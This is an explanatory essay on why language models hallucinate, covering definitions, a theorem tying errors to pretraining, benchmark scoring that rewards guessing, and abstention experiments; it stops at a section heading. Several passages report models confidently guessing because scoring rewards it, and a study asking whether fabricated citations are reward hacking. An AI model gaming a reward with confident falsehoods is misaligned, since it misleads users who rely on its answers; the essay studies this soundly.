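# Why language models hallucinate, and why late, subtle errors are harder to catch than early, obvious ones

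## What counts as a hallucination, and three meanings of early and late

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a language model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people now use them to draft legal briefs, medical notes and research summaries. Hallucinations have become rarer but have not gone away. A common claim is that early hallucinations are easy to catch and late ones are hard. This is difficult to test because people use both "hallucination" and "late" in several senses.

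### How a language model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from the user's prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a passage of n tokens is therefore a product:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

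The upright bar means "given". Each token the model chooses depends on the prompt and on everything it has already written, including its mistakes. The model usually draws the token at random, weighted by probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens (Šekrst, *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, 2026).

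No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. The calculation measures how well a token fits the text so far, and a wrong date can fit as well as the right one. Developers can add outside checks, such as a web search or a second program that reviews the answer, but the model still uses the same loop to write up the search results.

The probabilities come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and developers adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. In post-training, they use example answers, ratings and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". Post-training is meant to correct the resulting errors, but the usual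 ways of scoring models reward a confident guess more than an admission of ignorance.

In an earlier paper by the same group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since the right date is in autumn, but they had the form of a birthday, which the model could learn from countless examples. The paper also warns against blaming word-by-word writing in itself, since people speak one word at a time too.

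### What the word covers

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a perception without an outside stimulus, and the term fits language models badly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the objection that a language model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. Some researchers prefer "fabrication", and others prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for false stories that fill a gap in memory without intent to deceive.

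Researchers have not agreed on a technical meaning either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. Answers such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" warn the reader, so a test that marks them wrong and counts them as hallucinations mixes expressed uncertainty with confident errors.

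Older definitions also included nonsense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That suited systems whose output was often incoherent. Kim and colleagues point out that current models are fluent by default, so nearly everything they write is plausible on the surface. The researchers therefore use confidence as the criterion instead. Whether the criterion is plausibility or confidence, garbled text no longer counts as hallucination, because nobody mistakes it for information.

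A lie differs from a hallucination in that the speaker doesn't believe it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as stating something one believes is false with the intent that the receiver believe it. To find lies, they give a model an incentive to state something false, then ask it about the same point three times in a neutral setting. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count the answer under pressure as a lie. A model that hallucinates may give the same wrong answer in both settings.

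Three other faults can put a false sentence on the page by a different route:

- In a reasoning slip, the facts are right and the inference goes wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, offer 1 + 1 = 3 as the bare case.
- Outdated knowledge was once correct. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a model whose training data stop in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer was right until Paris held the Games in 2024.
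- A copied error comes from the source. If a company's report misstates its revenue and the summary repeats the figure, the summary is faithful and the report is wrong.

Taken literally, "plausible and false" would cover all three. I would still reserve "hallucination" for falsehoods that the model itself supplied as fact, because the remedies differ. Newer data corrects a stale answer but does nothing for an invented one. However, a reader who has only the finished text can seldom tell which kind of error occurred, and most counts of false claims mix them.

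### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Suppose a user gives a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that two researchers could disagree about whether a reply is a hallucination and both be right by their own standards. Someone who studies summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true.

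The two standards are factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with the document that the user supplied. Researchers often measure factuality as factual precision, the share of a text's claims that outside evidence supports. Claims here are the smallest statements that can be checked separately. Failures of faithfulness are either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a firm missed its forecasts according to the article but beat them according to the summary. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor refutes.

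Additions of this sort are often true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written news summaries. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were unsupported but correct, 421 were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm, and the other 55 misused something that was in the article. One summary, for example, expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct but wasn't in the article. The summarizer, BART, is old, and its error rate is no guide to current models. But about half of its unsupported additions were true, so counting all of them as hallucinations would give about twice the rate of counting only those that were false or impossible to confirm.

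Whether a true addition is a fault depends on what the reader wants. It may help someone catching up on the news, but an added clause, however common, misleads a lawyer who needs to know what a contract contains. We therefore keep both halves of the definition, with the source as the standard whenever the user has supplied one and asked the model to stick to it.

Some researchers define hallucination by groundedness instead. Bang and colleagues say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the input, whether or not the output is true. By this definition, the stale Olympic answer is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. But a true answer can be one. If the supplied document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination. This definition separates what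 the model did from what has changed in the world since, but it is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Fan and colleagues, who accept the groundedness view, address this by making the model cite its sources and then reading those sources. For someone about to rely on a document, groundedness is a less useful test than truth, because a false sentence does the same damage whether or not the training data contained it.

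Two awkward cases remain, and the first is the lucky guess. A model that invents birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, by the same process that produces its wrong answers. The definition here does not count a lucky guess as a hallucination, because the statement is true and no source contradicts it. Šekrst cites a stricter definition, under which content that the source cannot fully verify is a hallucination even if it is true. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge the model rather than its output. Repeating the question helps to expose guessing, as the three birthdays showed. Kim and colleagues use this idea to classify wrong answers. They reword the question about ten times without adding hints. If some wording brings out the right answer, they infer that the model can access the knowledge and class the error as a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses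 doubt, they class it as a confabulation, which proved much harder to fix.

The second awkward case is a true statement with an invented citation. We can settle it by splitting the sentence into two claims. The statement is one claim, and it is true. The citation amounts to another, that a certain work exists and supports the statement, which is false. Fan and colleagues call it a reference failure when the cited work does not exist or the citation details are wrong, and a content failure when the work exists but does not support what the model attributes to it. One of their examples describes SimpleQA, a real test set, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The SimpleQA paper exists and is cited correctly, but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time, so checking only that the reference is real would have missed the error.

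### Obvious and subtle errors

An obvious error is one that a reader can see from the text and common knowledge alone. A subtle error is one that a reader can find only by consulting a source or an expert. Here is an invented pair, about an invented drug trial whose published table gives 118 recoveries:

- Obvious: "Of the 240 patients in the trial, 310 recovered."
- Subtle: "Of the 240 patients in the trial, 181 recovered."

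A reader can reject the first sentence using arithmetic alone. The second is well-formed and believable, and nothing in it would prompt a reader to check the table. It is also more harmful, because it inflates the recovery rate from 49% to 75%. "Subtle" describes how hard an error is to notice, regardless of how much it matters.

Whether an error is subtle also depends on who is reading. The statistician who ran the trial would question the 181 immediately. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for and got "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and a member would know that all three answers were wrong. Most other people would have no reason to doubt the first, and might doubt the second only because its initials don't match.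 An error is therefore subtle relative to an ordinary reader of the document, who tends to know less about the subject than the person who would have written it by hand.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) used three answers to each question: one genuine, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. This kept differences in topic from explaining differences in how people judged the answers.

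### Three meanings of "late"

| Meaning | Where an early error occurs | Where a late error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the text | Near the beginning of one output | Near its end |
| Late in the session | In the first reply of a conversation, or the first step of a task | After many turns or steps |
| Later model | In the output of an older model | In the output of a more recent one |

People often switch between these three meanings without noticing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) uses the popular one, which compares older and newer models. It reports that the tools may be hallucinating less, and that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch while convincing ones slip past. A lawyer who complains that a chatbot "goes off" after an hour is talking about late in a session. An editor who finds the references at the back of a report worse than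 those at the front is talking about late in a text. The first sentence that a new model writes in a fresh conversation is early in the session and the text, but late in the sequence of models. Evidence about one meaning does not carry over to the others. For example, we can't conclude from reviewers tiring by page thirty that this year's models make subtler mistakes than those of 2023.

### The argument in four premises

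Put in full, the case for worrying about late errors has four premises:

1. Late errors are more frequent.
2. They are more plausible.
3. Readers check them less well.
4. Software does not make up the difference.

Premise 1 concerns the number of errors, and premises 2 to 4 concern the catch rate, the share of errors that a reader or a program finds. The number of errors that reach the person relying on the document is the number made, times the share that readers miss, times the share of those that software also misses. Suppose, for illustration, that the opening pages of a report contain ten errors. Readers catch eight and a program catches one of the other two, so one remains. The closing pages contain only six errors, but readers catch two and the program catches two of the other four, so two remain. Twice as many errors remain in the closing pages even though they had fewer to begin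 with, so the worry can be justified even where premise 1 is false.

Premise 1 looks false for later models, at least as a general rule, because Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have dropped substantially since the early models. It looks more plausible for sessions, where Fan and colleagues measured more hallucinations in later turns, and there is evidence that single texts drift from mostly correct claims to mostly false ones. The other premises can also fail independently. Premise 2 can fail when a long answer ends by contradicting its opening, because the contradiction makes the late errors easier to see. Premise 3 can fail when a reader turns straight to the conclusions and checks the last page harder than the middle. Premise 4 can fail when a program looks up every claim, since it may do as well on page thirty as on page one unless the later claims are of a kind it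 cannot look up.

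## Why training produces confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, give the most complete explanation of why models hallucinate. They prove that pretraining leaves a model unable to separate some true statements from false ones that look just like them, so it writes both. They also argue from incentives that test scoring keeps models guessing after post-training. The evidence for these two claims differs in kind and in strength.

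### The "Is it valid?" problem

Bad data explains some hallucinations, since a model that reads a falsehood often enough may repeat it. But the theorem assumes that every training text is true and shows that a model will produce falsehoods anyway. This needs proof because a model could avoid falsehoods by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training texts. Such a model would be bad at predicting new text, however, which is the purpose of pretraining.

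The proof compares writing statements with judging them. The judging task is a quiz in which the player marks plausible statements "valid" or "error". Half the statements come from real text, which is assumed to be all true, and half are falsehoods picked at random. Some are easy to mark. For example, "Greetings. How can I help?" is valid, and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is an error. Others are harder. In the paper's example, only someone who knew the people could tell that "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error.

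A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. It marks a text valid if that probability is above a cutoff of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. The theorem ties the model's mistakes in the quiz to its mistakes in writing:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, meaning that it contains at least one falsehood.
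- errᵢᵢᵥ is the model's error rate in the quiz ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and E is the set of plausible texts that are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- δ (delta) measures how far the model's output departs from real text at the cutoff. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|. Here p̂(T) is how often the model writes a text from T, and p(T) is how often such a text occurs in real writing.

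The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the quiz. One is to mark a falsehood as valid. The falsehoods share half the quiz equally, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model marks a falsehood as valid only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so its probability of writing that falsehood is more than twice the falsehood's weight in the quiz.

If the model rejects some true texts, their share of real writing is twice their share of the quiz, because true texts make up half the quiz. A model with a small δ produces texts from below the cutoff about as often as they occur in real writing. But only |V| texts are true, and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together, the true texts below the cutoff therefore have a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the output below the cutoff is false.

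To apply the formula to an example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below it, so the model labels them all as errors in the quiz. That is right for the false dates and wrong for the true one, so errᵢᵢᵥ is one half. No text has a probability above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's real error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

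### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would be uninformative if δ were large, since the right-hand side could fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. Developers pretrain a model by minimising its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over real texts x. The loss is high when the model gives those texts a low probability.

Suppose texts above the cutoff make up 30% of a model's output but 40% of real writing, so δ is 0.1. The loss would fall if the model multiplied the probabilities of all those texts by a number slightly above 1 and shrank the others to keep the total at 100%. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier is exactly δ in size. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so it tends to stop only where the slope is close to zero. The model must be flexible enough to make this adjustment, which is a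 mild condition for a large network.

δ is a weak measure of calibration, the match between how probable a model makes its answers and how often they are right. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and who predicts a 30% chance every morning, is calibrated in this sense without knowing anything about tomorrow. The same is true of the model that spread its bets over 365 birthdays. Its δ was zero and it was almost always wrong.

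There is some direct evidence that pretrained models are calibrated and that later training makes them less so. A 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers matched how often they were right, but afterwards the match was worse. So the theorem applies most directly to the pretrained model before post-training, which few people ever use.

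### Birthdays that appear only once

To get from a single birthday to a hallucination rate, we need to know how many questions fall outside what the model has learned. Kalai and colleagues answer this for "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random, and knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with any other. Birthdays come close to this, because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help the model predict the next.

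A pretrained model's error rate on facts such as birthdays should be at least about the singleton rate, which is the fraction of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The proof uses the birthdays the model has seen only once to estimate how many it has never seen. The errors it counts are on the unseen birthdays, since the model might have memorised the ones it saw once. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Suppose a naturalist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species that turned up only once. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably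 many others that have not turned up yet.

Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues use a known guarantee that, with a million samples, the estimate falls within about half a percentage point of the true value at least 95% of the time. For birthdays, the missing mass is the chance that the next question concerns someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data. The model can do no better than a random guess on such a question. The proof makes this precise by treating the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training ended, which is valid because they had no influence on training.

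The full bound for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the bound is about 18.9%, less δ. With a million examples it falls to about 7.7%, so the rule of thumb is close to guaranteed only with a lot of data. The paper also describes a calibrated model that memorises everything it sees, guesses evenly among the possible answers otherwise, and has an error rate of just under 20%. The bound is therefore close to the best a calibrated model can do.

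Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. The theorem already allows for such examples, and a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the writers of its training text did. Those writers mostly stated birthdays they knew, so a model that imitates them will usually give a date, even when it has not learned the right one.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The smaller rise in hallucination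 fits the theory because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

In their second experiment, Miao and Kearns used this subtraction to reduce hallucination. If calibrated models must err, deliberately miscalibrating a model might reduce its errors. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and, late in training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about those examples, so it wrote fewer biographies that it was uncertain about. In the smallest model, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, and it recalled facts on request about as accurately as before. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10%.

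These experiments support the direction of the relationship, but I would not conclude more from them. The models are tiny by current standards, the facts are artificial, and a model that keeps returning to the same few biographies has lost some of its range. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original bound, also reviewed the paper for the journal.

### Why the errors look right

The theorem also shows what sort of error to expect. Spelling, grammar and the layout of a legal citation follow patterns that recur millions of times, so a model can learn to tell good examples from bad ones. It does well on those quiz items and rarely makes such errors in its own writing. Birthdays, page numbers and settlement amounts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare the difference to sorting pet photos. With enough labelled photos, a program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no number of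 photos will let it work out each animal's birthday.

The typical error of a well-trained model is therefore a wrong detail in a correct form. When the group asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", from Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three invented titles are in the right field and sound like dissertations, and the universities are plausible.

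These errors are subtle. As models improve, more data and larger networks help most with the regular part of language, so the errors that a reader could see from the text alone should disappear first. A later model's remaining errors should therefore be more plausible, though not necessarily more numerous.

Some errors instead occur because the model is poorly suited to the task, even though a simple rule exists. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word one letter at a time and counted correctly. A better method fixed this error without any new facts, but it would not have fixed a wrong birthday.

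Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper is mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. A high rate of invented references is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but the singleton rate does not explain it.

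The setting is also simpler than a real document. The theorem counts a text as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date is treated the same as one with twenty. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that questions are of the same kind in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail, so the simplifications mostly weaken the bound. However, the theorem doesn't account for where in a text an error occurs, so it can't be used to determine whether a wrong date is more likely on the first page or the thirtieth.

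### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues similarly that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that poor incentives increase it.

Kalai and colleagues reject this reading of their result. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still holds because δ is large. The program says "I don't know" far more often than people do in real text, so it is badly calibrated as an imitation of that text. A model that never errs must therefore depart from the statistics of its training data, and post-training can make it do so. Even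 on problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a strong cipher, a model can avoid hallucinating if "I don't know" counts as a valid reply.

The term "calibrated" can mislead here. A model that declines whenever it is unsure has a large δ because it imitates its training text poorly, but it may judge its own chances of being right very well, which is what most people want from a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues call this second ability "behavioral calibration" and define it as answering only when the chance of being right is above a given threshold. It may also be easier to achieve than accuracy. In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out which of its answers are likely to be right.

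The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but people want a language model to write new sentences, not just return stored answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off between avoiding errors and producing a wide range of outputs. As Kalai and colleagues summarise this work, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can make fewer errors by limiting the range of its outputs, and the question-and-answer program does this by giving up nearly all of that range.

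So the two sides are closer than they sound. Some failures are unavoidable if a refusal counts as a failure, because some questions have no answer that the model could know. Under the definition used here, only a confident falsehood counts, so no failure is strictly unavoidable. A developer still has to choose how much breadth and helpfulness to give up to avoid confident falsehoods, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice.

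### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training reduces hallucination but still leaves a lot of guessing, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A guess therefore never scores worse on average, however small p is, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know.

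*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) qualifies this. On a multiple-choice test, a blind guess always has some chance of being right, so guessing is strictly better than declining. When the model must write its own answer, guessing helps only if the model has at least some information about the answer. The paper also describes the same scoring in training. When developers use a set of school maths problems for reinforcement learning, a response gets no reward unless it contains a number matching the correct answer, so an honest refusal gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

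Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that appear on influential leaderboards or serve as leaderboards themselves, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The exception was WildBench, in which a second model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. But its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 while a fair reply with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, still lists right-or-wrong scoring for tests including IFBench and MMMU Pro, though it uses graded rubrics for some medical questions.

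Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first said nothing about scoring, then told the models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
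| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini did better in the first comparison, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini did better. It answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions than before, with correct answers rising by about 6 points and wrong ones by about 56. This suggests that fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding were right.

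None of this proves that scoring caused the guessing, which could have other causes, such as human raters' preference for confident replies. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the explanations with four preregistered experiments. He asked open models at successive stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine, and checked whether the works they cited existed. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it.

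This apparent conflict with the theorem, which places the origin of errors in pretraining, may arise partly because post-trained models also cite more and so have more chances to invent references. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations did not have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

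Naboulsi also trained a simple judge to choose between answers by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the works existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. A reward like this would encourage fabrication. However, he had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. The other results could have occurred simply because the model was following requests for sources. He concludes "possibly, but not proven", because settling the matter would require changing the reward during training and observing the effect. His automatic checker also tended to miss real works when its web searches degraded, so some of the fabrication rates may be too high.

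### Stating the penalty in the question

A familiar remedy for guessing is to take away points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − L × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points and should decline. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Giving 75% credit for declining, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same choices as a penalty of 3.

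Exam boards have used such penalties for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty, as a fair exam does, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust its caution to match, so a model that suits one penalty will do badly under another. The right penalty also depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, whereas an invented weight limit for a lift could kill someone. If the question includes the penalty, a single model can in principle do well at every level by declining to guess more often as the penalty rises.

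To see how open rubrics would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment in February 2026 with four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations to the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". The method works because guesses tend to vary between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did.

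The table gives the results for questions that did not mention scoring. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1. The other shares follow from these by subtraction, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
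| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so developers who want to rank higher on a leaderboard have an incentive to leave it out.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 expressed as equivalent credit for declining to answer. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. Stating the rule helped even without the check, raising GPT-5's score at that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

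At a penalty of zero, declining to answer has no benefit, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains there, such as 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, come from a second attempt at the question rather than from caution.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right, even though the question told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues show that, in all cases but one, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. However, they were still overconfident and did not decline often enough.

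### Whether new scoring would be enough

The experiment shows that open rubrics would favour a more careful model in a comparison, but not that developers who adopted them would end up with a more careful model. That depends on whether models can follow a stated threshold, and the other tests of this have had conflicting results.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models hardly adjust how often they answer when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. Its test, RiskEval, states the penalty and uses questions ranging from school mathematics to graduate-level science. Even when the penalty was high enough that a model should have declined most questions, the models still answered nearly all of them. Scores improved when the researchers afterwards treated a question as declined if the model's stated confidence was too low to justify answering at that penalty.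 The stated confidence was therefore of some use, but the models did not act on it when deciding whether to answer.

The wording of the rule may explain part of the disagreement. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study by Zong and colleagues in which models responded far more to a reward for declining than to a penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues used rewards in their main experiment, while RiskEval used penalties. But when Kalai and colleagues tried penalties in a small trial, the results were similar, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different questions and models.

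*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, when given no confidence threshold in its instructions, tended to decline to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula above, that policy is right if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points, a penalty far too lenient for legal or medical work. When the instructions did set a threshold, the model followed it only partly, because its confidence affected its decisions about two-thirds as much as it should have.

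If instructions are not enough, developers can train the model with a reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to do this and found that a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without severe harm to performance, particularly in larger models. This comes closer to testing the incentive argument, because it changes the reward and observes the result. But the size of the reward matters. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites work by Che and colleagues in which this kind of training collapsed and the model declined everything. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid crude policies by training on sets of questions together. It rewards the model for ranking its safer answers above its riskier ones, so that a user can choose a tolerable error rate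 and the system can decline to give answers that rank too low to meet it.

Better measures of confidence would not be a substitute for changing right-or-wrong scoring. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, already reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach a confidence of 0% to each answer and have a perfect calibration score. A reader who ignored the confidence figures would see only false answers. Web search supplies many facts that the model lacks, but when a search is inconclusive, right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess.

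A test can state its penalty for wrong answers, but people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to real life. A lawyer who asks for the leading cases on a point does not mention a penalty for false ones, so the model, or the company that deploys it, has to infer the stakes. OpenAI's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

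Caution also deprives users of some correct answers. With the consistency check, the four models left between 30% and 49% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and some of the answers they withheld were right. For Grok 4, the check reduced correct answers by 13 percentage points and wrong ones by 32. That is a good trade for someone preparing a court filing but perhaps a poor one for someone settling an argument about a film. A developer whose model declines half of all hard questions may also lose customers to one whose model always answers. I know of no good measurement of how users weigh missing answers against wrong ones, so it is hard to say whether better scoring would last under commercial pressure.

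## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

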